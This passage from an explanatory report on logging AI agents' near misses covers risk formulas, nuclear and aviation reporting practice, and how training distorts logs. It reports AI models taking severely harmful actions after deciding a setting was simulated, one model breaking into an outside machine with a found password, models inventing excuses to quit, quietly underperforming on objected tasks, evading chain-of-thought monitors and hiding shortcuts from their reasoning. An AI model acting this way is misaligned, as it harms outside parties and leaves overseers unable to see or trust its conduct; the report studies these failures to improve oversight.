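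| Follow-up | Who will change what, and by when | Database team: repair the backup today and give agents read-only accounts by Friday. Engineer: correct the settings today. Send the trajectory to the model's developer. |

How to classify the event depends on where the hazard came from, how far the event had progressed and which barriers remained. This one is a near miss because the agent had adopted a harmful plan and nothing other than the stop would have prevented the loss.

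Engineers have to record the pending action exactly because they will use it to test the barriers. If the agent refused before writing a command, they should leave the pending action field empty and note any command from a replay separately. Otherwise a later reader may think the agent wrote that command in the original run.

The word "plausible" limits the estimate of harm, because a reviewer could imagine almost any stop having prevented a catastrophe. Here the agent had full rights and the backup didn't work, so a permanent loss required no further bad luck. If the backup had worked, the worst plausible harm would have been that those customers couldn't log in for a few hours.

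The log should quote the agent's reason without treating it as the cause, because models sometimes make up reasons to stop. When Anthropic examined training episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a constraint, it classified 18.6% of them as manufactured excuses to give up. In one episode, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible. A reviewer can test a stated reason by editing the relevant fact and replaying the run. If the shop's agent still stops when the server's name clearly belongs to a test copy, something other than the stated reason caused the stop.

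The resampled stop rate means little unless the entry records where the replays began. If they began after the agent had written that the server was live, the agent would probably stop in nearly all of them. Starting just before the recheck also allows for the possibility that the agent never checks. In this example, the agent deleted the accounts in 36 of the 200 replays, so the stop rate was 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 87%. Since replays take time and computing power, a company could reserve them for stops where the worst plausible harm is serious and no other barrier would have prevented it.

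Software can fill in some of this, such as the pending action and the agent's words, but a person has to test the barriers. The entry should also link to the full trajectory and give the exact model version, because nobody can repeat the replays without them.

### What never reaches the log

A model can consider a harmful option and drop it without writing anything down. Anthropic found some evidence of unwritten thoughts in the Mythos 5 run using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. If the model did leave these doubts unwritten, it could do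 the same with a harmful plan it abandoned.

Written reasoning may also become a less reliable source. OpenAI reports that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when researchers instructed them to. OpenAI has seen no sign that the models hide reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Evasion could still affect a log of stops, because a model may need very little reasoning to decide against a single command.

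Refusals are even harder to find when the agent doesn't declare them. An agent that objects to a task can deliberately do it badly or falsely claim that something blocked it, and the log will then show an ordinary failure. If the agent refuses openly, the refusal appears in the log, and someone can reconsider the task or give it to a person.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants in a simulated AI lab. It found no sabotage, but the models openly refused to help with some of the research.

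An engineer can't identify an undeclared refusal with certainty from a single run, because agents also fail at tasks they don't object to. A monitor that reads one run at a time could easily mistake the refusal for an ordinary failure. The engineer would have to compare results across many similar tasks. Suppose an agent completes 30% of the graded items in ordinary tasks but only 20% in matched tasks it objects to. The engineer would need about 300 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

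## What do recorded stops say about the risk that remains?

A company that logs its agents' stops will want to know how much harm to expect next month. A simple formula connects the two:

expected harms = N × d × f × b

N is the number of runs. The demand rate, d, is the share of runs in which the model's judgment has to prevent a harmful action. The failure rate, f, is the share of those demands in which the model doesn't stop, and b is the chance that every later barrier then fails too. For example, if a million runs a month contain 102 demands, the model fails to stop in 2 of them, and the later barriers all fail in 10% of such cases, the company should expect 0.2 harms a month, or one every five months.

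A log of stops covers only part of this formula.

| Factor | What a log of stops shows | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| N, runs | Nothing | A count of all runs, which the scaffolding can keep |
| d, demand rate | The demands that ended in a stop the monitor found | The failures to stop, and an estimate of missed stops and undeclared refusals |
| f, failure rate | Only the successes | A count of the runs in which the model did not stop |
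| b, failure of later barriers | Only the barriers that an engineer tested for each entry | Tests on cases in which the model had already failed |

If an agent sends a harmful command and a permission check rejects it, the model has failed to stop, but no harm follows and nobody files an incident. The company has to count these runs along with its incidents, or it will underestimate f. It also has to measure b on cases in which the model failed, because a common-cause failure can make b much higher in those cases than in ordinary tests.

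### Two months at one company

Suppose that in one month 100 runs stop and 2 do not. In the next month, 300 stop and 3 do not.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stopped | 100 | 300 |
| Runs that did not stop | 2 | 3 |
| Demands | 102 | 303 |
| Failure rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected harms, if later barriers fail 10% of the time | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The failure rate has halved, but more harmful actions reach the next barrier and the expected harm is 50% higher. A manager who looked only at the failure rate would wrongly conclude that the expected harm had fallen.

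The number of runs also matters. If it rose from one million to three million, the rate at which agents failed to stop fell from two per million runs in the first month to one per million in the second. Each run became safer, but the company as a whole became more dangerous to outsiders. If the number of runs stayed the same, each run became more dangerous too.

The counts are also too small to show that the failure rate really fell. Even if the rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 37% chance of two or more of the five failures happening in the first month.

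### Why the count might rise

Recorded stops tripled between the two months. Apart from a larger number of runs, there are three likely reasons:

- More danger: a faulty prompt or a wave of planted instructions may have led more runs towards harm. Failures to stop should then rise roughly in line with stops.
- A better model: a model that stops more reliably turns failures into stops. In the first month there were only two failures to convert, so this can't explain 200 extra stops. It could explain a large rise if the old model rarely stopped. Replacing a model that stops 5.5% of the time with one that stops 50% of the time would multiply the count by nine.
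- Better detection: the agents may have stopped just as often before, but the monitor found fewer of the stops.

A better model can also make the count fall. If it forms fewer harmful plans of its own, it has fewer to abandon.

Better detection can make a rising failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose the monitor found 30% of stops in the first month and 90% in the second, while the company noticed every failure. The true number of stops was then about 333 in both months, and the failure rate rose from 0.6% to 0.9%, although the log seems to show that it halved. The company can estimate the true number of stops by dividing each month's recorded count by the share of planted stops that the monitor finds.

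### What a month without failures proves

A model that stops on each of 100 demands could still have a failure rate well above zero. If it had a 3% chance of failing on each demand, independently of the others, it would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 100 times (0.97^100).

Statisticians use this reasoning to set a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the rate *f* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For *n* independent demands, they solve (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives an *f* of about 3/*n*.

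| Independent demands without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but a company that relies on the bound after 100 clean demands has to allow for up to nine failures in a month with 300 demands. To show that an agent stops 99.99% of the time, the company would need about 30,000 clean demands. Even at that rate, there would be a 7% chance that at least one of 700 independent agents goes ahead.

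The bound assumes that the demands are independent. If the 100 demands came from ten tasks that the company ran ten times each, and every run of the same task ended the same way, the company has only ten independent observations and the bound is 26%. Repeated runs can share a mistake, as when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four runs of its test.

Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could get the flag only by stealing credentials and reading a private dataset. None of its eight production models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, so the scenario can reveal a model that is willing to attack. The error bar on the 38% is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, zero attacks would put the upper bound on its attack rate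 at about 6%.

A bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the sample. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in Anthropic's sandbox tests, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of runs of a different scenario. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its scope. Any number of clean runs on other exercises would have provided little evidence about this one.

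### Heinrich's triangle

Some safety managers have tried to estimate how many serious accidents to expect from the number of minor ones. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich used an insurance company's records to argue that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events without injury. If this ratio were fixed and applied to AI agents, a company that logged 300 stops could expect one serious harm, and could halve the number of serious harms it expects by halving the stops.

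Nobody can check these figures. According to an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), Heinrich's original data are not available, and it is unclear what he meant by a serious or minor injury.

Later data don't fit a fixed ratio. In 2008, *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* reported that the proportions varied widely across emergency department visits and studies of medication errors. In British road accidents, they changed systematically.

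Minor events can still help predict serious ones. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from 2000 to 2012 for more than 25,000 US mines. They compared incidents at each mine in one year with deaths at the same mine the next year. Each additional reportable event without injury raised the odds of a death by 8%, or by 2% after they allowed for injuries and hours worked.

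Yorio and Moore's results depended on how they sorted injuries by severity. With the government's categories, an injury that cost a miner days of work raised the odds of a later death by 10%, while an injury classed as milder raised them by 19%. When they grouped mines by the number of lost days instead, the expected triangle appeared. They conclude that reducing minor events should reduce deaths, but by an unknown proportion.

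They also suggest why events without injury predicted deaths. About 75% of these events were unplanned falls from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. A cancelled database deletion is similar because it has the same cause as a completed one. Including refusals to write insulting emails in the same count would make it less useful for predicting lost data, because those refusals don't share that cause.

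A fixed ratio is even less plausible for agents than for mines. The ratio of stops to failures is (1 − f) / f, where f is the model's failure rate, so it changes whenever that rate does. In the two-month example, it rose from 50 stops per failure to 100. In the replays of Anthropic's research model from action 1,238, the model stopped once for every 17 failures.

### How the nuclear regulator ranks events

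The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the danger of each event separately. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its main aim was to evaluate the risk from all operating plants together.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method, which works roughly like this:

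1. Plants report events such as emergency shutdowns and failed safety equipment. An initial screening removes about 85% of the reports.
2. For each event that needs detailed study, an analyst adjusts a computer model of that particular plant to match what happened. If a generator failed, the model treats it as failed.
3. The model calculates how likely the event was to end in core damage, given the further failures that could have followed. NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability.
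4. If equipment was out of order but nothing had started an accident, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.
5. The analyst considers whether the crew could have recovered, checks how far uncertain assumptions affect the answer, and passes the work to a second analyst.

An event generally counts as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

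NRC's records include cases of people correcting their own mistakes, much as an agent does when it self-corrects. In 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek plant carried out two procedures at the same time, which was not allowed, and 9,200 gallons of reactor coolant drained into a storage tank. The operators immediately realised what was wrong and closed a valve. NRC still put the chance of core damage at 3 in 1,000, which makes the event a significant precursor.

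In 2024, an operator at Watts Bar closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two cooling systems while the other was down for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. Inspectors rated the event as having very low safety significance, so it didn't count as a precursor. In both cases people quickly reversed a mistake, but the estimated danger differed by a factor of more than 3,000.

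A count of events would hide how much they differ in risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

### Scoring an agent's stop

Engineers could score an agent's stop in a similar way. They would treat any barrier that had failed as failed, use replays to estimate how often the model doesn't stop, and multiply that rate by the chance that the remaining barriers fail. One stop would not count as proof that the model always stops, just as the quick reaction at Wolf Creek did not reduce the estimate to zero.

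The online shop's agent cancelled its deletion in 82% of replays, so it failed to stop in 18%. The other figures below are invented.

| Protection behind the model | Chance that it fails | Chance that the event would have ended in lost accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the backup does not work | 100% | 18% |
| An action check that misses 40% of such commands | 40% | 7.2% |
| A read-only account, set up wrongly 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.018% |

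Adding up these scores gives the expected number of harms for the whole log. Suppose 3 of the month's 300 stops resemble the top row and 297 resemble the bottom row. The total is about 0.6 expected losses, and the three dangerous stops account for 91% of it. The company should fix the backup before it spends time on the other 297.

Dhodapkar and Pishori have calculated something close to a conditional harm probability for agents. In their simulated office tasks, an agent at the mild risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps if it was doing research or communication. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% whatever risk level the agent started from. Their average of 46% is far from both figures, so engineers would need separate estimates for different kinds of task. The figures could also be quite different for another model.

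The larger problem is that engineers know far less about how likely agents are to fail than about how likely nuclear plants are to fail. The NRC has a risk model for each plant, and it sends every precursor analysis to the plant's operator for a 30-day review. Even so, most of these models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, and analysts have to judge those risks from other information.

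For agents, the model and its barriers change often, and small changes in a situation can alter the result. Adding a neutral sentence at the start of the research model's reasoning raised its stop rate from 5.5% to 14%. Suppose engineers know only that a model fails to stop between 0.1% and 3% of the time, and that its monitor then misses between 1% and 46% of harmful actions. The chance of harm could then be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 70. With estimates this rough, a threshold of 1 in a million would mean little.

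The estimates are more useful for the worst stops. The research model failed in most replays whether it stopped in 5.5% or 14% of them, so the event was serious on either estimate. A company could therefore sort its stops into a few wide bands, such as above 10%, 1% to 10% and below 1%, with a separate category for stops whose later barriers are untested.

### Why stops in tests may not carry over

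Companies could get better estimates by creating dangerous situations in tests and counting how often the model stops. Anthropic did this after the incidents by building a capture-the-flag scenario that the model could solve only by leaving the stated scope. An AI auditor ran the scenario on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a booby-trapped package, deceived a person or broke into an outside system.

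| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, and the difference between the two is too small to be reliable with 150 runs. Both took severely harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to act harmfully when they reached it.

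The setting really was simulated, and the models harmed nobody. Anthropic notes that the auditor may have given the simulation away, for example by writing messages from supposed humans that read like the work of an AI. The lack of harm is only limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 also called the internet simulated in the real incident, and it was wrong. A model that holds back only when it believes a situation is real can cause harm when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

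It is also unclear whether the stated belief causes the harmful action. A model might instead adopt the belief because it permits an action that would complete the task. In Anthropic's replays of the original incident, more realistic evidence changed Mythos 5's statements about its setting but hardly changed how often it went ahead with the action.

The 33% can't go straight into the formula either. Anthropic says the auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. If the rate carried over, the expected number of severely harmful runs in a million would be 33 with such conditions arising once in 10,000 runs, and 0.33 with them arising once in a million.

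Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

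These figures show what models can do when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Li and colleagues point out that the bias could go either way, since a model might behave well because it is being watched or badly because it treats the situation as having no consequences.

There is evidence that test awareness can make a model look safer than it is. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites similar work in which changing a model's internal signs of test awareness changed how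 often it complied with harmful requests. A model that refuses in a test might therefore comply in use.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. The size of the bias probably depends on the model and the situation, so a correction measured on one model may be wrong for another.

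Engineers can't solve the problem by discarding runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity they could inspect. In every model they found a signal that helped to separate tests from real conversations. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model had noticed the test. The strength of the signal also poorly predicted which responses mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues describe the opposite problem in another case, where an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

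If a model stops in 99% of dangerous situations in tests but only 95% in real use, 300 dangerous situations in real use will produce about 15 failures, rather than the 3 expected from the tests. Companies should therefore count stops in tests separately from stops in real use. Testers decide how often a test becomes dangerous, so stops in tests can't be used to estimate how often dangerous situations arise in real use. Replays that begin just before a stop in real use are a better guide to the failure rate, because the history up to that point is real, even though the tool results after it are invented.

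## What happens when people or models are judged by the log?

A company can estimate its remaining risk only if its log is accurate, and keeping it accurate is harder once entries affect somebody's bonus or a model's training. A pilot can leave an embarrassing mistake out of a report, and an engineer can dismiss an alert as a false alarm. Training can also change what a model writes about its plans without changing the plans.

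### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects pilots' reports of errors that could lead the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, to suspend their licences. The reports go to NASA instead of the FAA. According to AOPA, an association of pilots, the airline pilots' union insisted on this, telling the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information". The FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, then fought within the bureaucracy for strong immunity so that people would talk.

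The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the protection works. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA doesn't ask for the reports and doesn't use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

The FAA may still hear of a violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. Limited immunity covers that case. The FAA can record that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

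- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years.
- The pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days, which the returned strip can prove.

A pilot who strays into closed airspace after misreading a chart can report it and keep flying, but one who enters on purpose gets no immunity.

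Some airlines run their own reporting programmes, which are more like a developer's internal log. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the FAA also gives pilots limited immunity from discipline when they report to these programmes.

### Just culture and the effect of blame

Hospitals use the term "just culture" for the related idea that managers should respond to the choice a person made and not to how badly things turned out. If a nurse picks up the wrong vial because two labels look alike, the manager supports the nurse and gets the labels changed. If a nurse skips a barcode scan because everyone on the ward skips it, the manager coaches the nurse and finds out why staff avoid the scan. Managers discipline only people who knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. In principle, the response is the same whether or not the patient was harmed. Aviation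 is stricter, because an accident removes the pilot's immunity even if the slip was innocent.

Some evidence suggests that fear keeps people from reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if lawyers couldn't obtain them for a lawsuit. The survey didn't measure whether they actually filed more. Wei and Heim also find a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

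Protection from blame isn't always enough. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for US railroads, modelled on the aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Staff who report a hazard probably also want to see it fixed.

People also respond to the exact wording of a reporting rule. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

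Numerical targets for near misses encourage the same behaviour. If a manager offers a bonus for fewer than ten near misses a month, staff can earn it by preventing the tenth or by calling it something else. If the manager instead demands ten reports from each person, staff may fill the log with trivial hazards such as loose carpet tiles. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

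### A team whose model stops often

Suppose one team at an AI company logs 300 cases a month of a model stopping itself, and another logs 20. The first team may just run more agents or have a better monitor, but a director who ranks teams by this number would conclude that its model is more dangerous. The second team could protect its ranking by reviewing fewer runs.

A team could keep its count low without anyone lying. Many stops are borderline, and a reviewer who knows that each entry counts against the team can leave every doubtful case out of the log. Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag after finding that reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments. It doesn't say that those reviewers feared blame, but the episode shows how easily a reviewer can remove a correct warning from view.

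The company could borrow from aviation's incident reporting. It could have the log kept by a group that doesn't set the team's pay or decide when the team's model launches. It could also promise not to penalise a team for any near miss the team reports within ten days, and withdraw that promise from anyone who switches off a monitor or alters a trajectory.

Confidentiality is harder to copy, because a useful entry links to the full trajectory and names the exact model version, which usually identifies the team. Staff therefore have to be protected mainly by immunity, and they have to trust it. Airlines run some of their reporting programmes with labour unions, which, as Wei and Heim point out, hardly exist in the AI industry. No organisation can bargain for AI engineers as the pilots' union did for pilots.

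Wei and Heim write that reporting systems rarely manage both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A company could separate the two by basing the decision to release a model on incidents and on the failure rate in tests, and using near misses to find things to repair. This would be one answer to the objection that a company can't ignore its own log when it makes that decision. A team with 300 stops would then have to show what it had fixed, which is more useful than discussing why the number is so high.

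### When training punishes what a model writes

Training can make a model's log unreliable, much as the fear of losing a licence can make a person's reports unreliable. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score drops whenever the model's reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, training rewards the model equally for taking fewer shortcuts and for mentioning fewer.

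This happened at Google by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

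If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the change looks like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Taken without mention | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning quadrupled, but an engineer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

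Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But this was one small run, and a shortcut on a training task is different from a plan to delete a database. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

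Anthropic, like Google, has had such accidents. It discovered that a fraction of its runs had trained on the chain of thought, and traced this to several configuration errors. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software, partly to make such accidents less likely.

When an agent stops before acting, the only record is its written reasoning. An agent that plans a deletion and then drops the plan leaves only a few sentences, whereas one that switches off a backup and then restores it leaves two tool calls. If a developer lowered the model's score for every near miss in the log, the easiest way for the model to raise its score might be to leave those sentences out. The log would then have fewer entries, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have less evidence in the cases where the agent didn't stop.

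The penalty can also affect the model's reasoning indirectly. If a monitor reads the chain of thought and its alarms lower the score, training favours reasoning that doesn't trigger them. When Anthropic added a classifier for sandbox escapes to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid teaching the model to evade detection.

Engineers can look for this effect by counting near misses in an agent's actions separately from those that appear only in its reasoning. If a model is getting safer, both counts should normally fall. If only the reasoning count falls, the model may have stopped writing its plans down. That pattern would justify a closer look but wouldn't be proof, since the model might be considering fewer bad options while still making the same slips in its actions.

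Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because CoTControl, the test for the ability, did not yet exist. A developer may therefore not know how much a given model could leave out of its written reasoning.

### When training rewards stops

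Rewarding a model for stopping can also go wrong, though it sounds safer than punishing near misses. Suppose the online shop's agent earned a point for each self-correction. It would score higher by drafting the deletion and cancelling it than by checking the server's name before planning anything, so the log would fill with near misses created by the reward.

A reward that Anthropic meant to encourage honesty backfired by leading Claude Mythos Preview to pile disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. In February 2026, after noticing this and other signs that the model was gaming its training, the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

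Models can also invent reasons to give up. Anthropic's classifier flagged some Mythos 5 training episodes for biased reasoning, in which the model argues its way around a constraint. In 18.6% of those episodes, the model invented an excuse to give up. The only more common argument, at 42.1%, was that the tests wouldn't check something.

The classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of all training episodes, so invented excuses appeared in roughly 3 to 6 episodes per thousand. Stops worth logging may be much rarer than that. If a company's agents made excuses at this rate in a million runs that contained 100 such stops, the excuses would outnumber the stops by at least 30 to 1. Rewarding every stop would mostly reward excuses and would probably produce more of them.

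In a better design, Anthropic made ordinary training tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, such as a missing permission. The model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and made no effort to get around the obstacle. An agent that started an attack and then called it off would earn nothing, so this design doesn't reward staged stops.

Anthropic left these tasks out of Mythos 5 because it feared they would make the model lazy. It had trained one version with early forms of the tasks and another without them. It found weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier and very little evidence that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

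The company now calls this a mistake. It no longer believes the tasks did much to make the model lazy, and it thinks removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of such alignment tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better.

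| Version | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

These scores measure how a model argues, not how often it stops. They are still relevant because Mythos 5 argued itself out of its early objection to publishing a malicious package.

The released version also differed in that its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. An agent that asks which server it is connected to has stopped at the best time, before making a harmful plan. The penalty may discourage some necessary questions too, because a model can't always tell in advance whether a question is needed.

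### Giving a model a way out

Developers can make stopping easier without rewarding it. Anthropic offered its research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, provided it gave a valid justification. The model always used the command soon after losing its target, but used it less often in replays that began later, while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real. By then it had started looking for other ways to finish the task, which may be why it was less likely to stop.

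The model's stated intentions had much less effect. In another test, Anthropic interrupted the model and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but it carried on with the task in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

The exit test changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the command, the promise of no penalty or the explicit permission mattered most. It also doesn't show how often the model would use the same command to get out of a difficult task that it could have finished. A developer could measure this by giving the same instructions with solvable tasks and counting how many the model abandons. If the number is high, somebody needs to check the model's justifications.

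A model also needs a way to stop that works. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose abort command was broken, tried to give up eight times. It also looked for permitted ways to reach the target it had cut off, found none, and explored until it reached the third party's machine. There it found a password in a file, used it to take administrator control, and changed the system's settings to make access easier. The run ended only when the model used up its token allowance.

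Scoring this run by a single number would be misleading, because a count of attempted stops makes the model look exceptionally cautious and a count of incidents includes only the break-in. Anthropic is less worried by this case than by the other three, largely because the model kept trying to abort. But the model considered that it might be attacking an unrelated party in only about 1% of its reasoning passages, and it never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission.

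In a just culture, a good manager would repair the broken command but would not excuse the break-in. This distinction is harder to make in training. If a developer gave the whole run a low score, training would discourage the eight attempts to give up along with the attack.

### Should the log be used in training?

The most cautious policy is to keep the log out of training. The model then gains nothing by hiding its plans, and the log remains an independent measure of its behaviour. Anthropic's newest models show why such a measure is valuable. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 for biased reasoning, far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic had not been tracking this trait closely when it trained the two newer models, so the improvement can't come from training them to pass that test.

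Complete separation is difficult, though. If engineers compare ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest near misses, they may pick the one that writes least about its plans. Choosing among ten versions favors this behavior far less strongly than thousands of training updates would, but it still favors it. The policy also means that the company would know about a recurring fault in its model and do nothing to correct it.

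A less restrictive policy is to use the log only to repair environments and barriers. During its freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using and reinstated each only after fixing it. It now advises outside testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no internet access, which may be false. Repairs like these remove the causes of close calls, and none gives a model a reason to write less openly.

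But the company can only repair surroundings it controls. A customer's agent will eventually face an impossible task, a misleading prompt and an account with too many permissions. If the model tends to attack whatever it can reach in such situations, somebody has to change the model.

Training on lessons from the log is therefore sometimes justified, and the experiment with extra alignment tasks suggests that it can work. The failures at Google and Anthropic point to several safeguards:

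- Build new tasks around the cause of a near miss. Don't score the logged trajectory itself, which may mix good and bad behaviour.
- Score what the agent does, and keep its reasoning hidden from whatever assigns the score.
- Mix impossible tasks with solvable versions of the same tasks, so that giving up pays only when it is right.
- Keep at least one monitor and one set of tests out of training, to check whether any improvement is real.

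These precautions reduce the danger of teaching a model to hide things, but they don't remove it. A model can also learn to take harmful actions that the scoring software doesn't detect. In Google's run, about one shortcut in nine already went unmentioned at the start of training.

Repairs have fewer side effects, so it makes sense to try them first and use replays to check whether they are enough. At the online shop, engineers could correct the connection settings, state clearly in the prompt which server is live, and replay the run from the beginning. If the agent no longer plans to delete live accounts, the shop has probably fixed the cause. If it still drafts the deletion in a fifth of the replays, the fault lies at least partly in the model, and the model's developer has good reason to build training tasks around it.

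## Which of these events must be reported outside the developer?

No AI reporting law in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to report a near miss simply because harm was close. Most thresholds in these laws require harm to have already happened, so they usually exclude cases where an agent stops in time. A few events without harm can still qualify in California, and voluntary schemes now cover many more.

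### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
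- serious harm to property or the environment

If an agent came within one command of shutting down a power station and then stopped, none of these would have happened.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for the first report. They have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code mentions near misses only as background to a serious incident, when the developer's report should include any related patterns it knows of, such as data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore not learn that an agent had repeatedly stopped itself until the agent fails to do so and a serious incident results.

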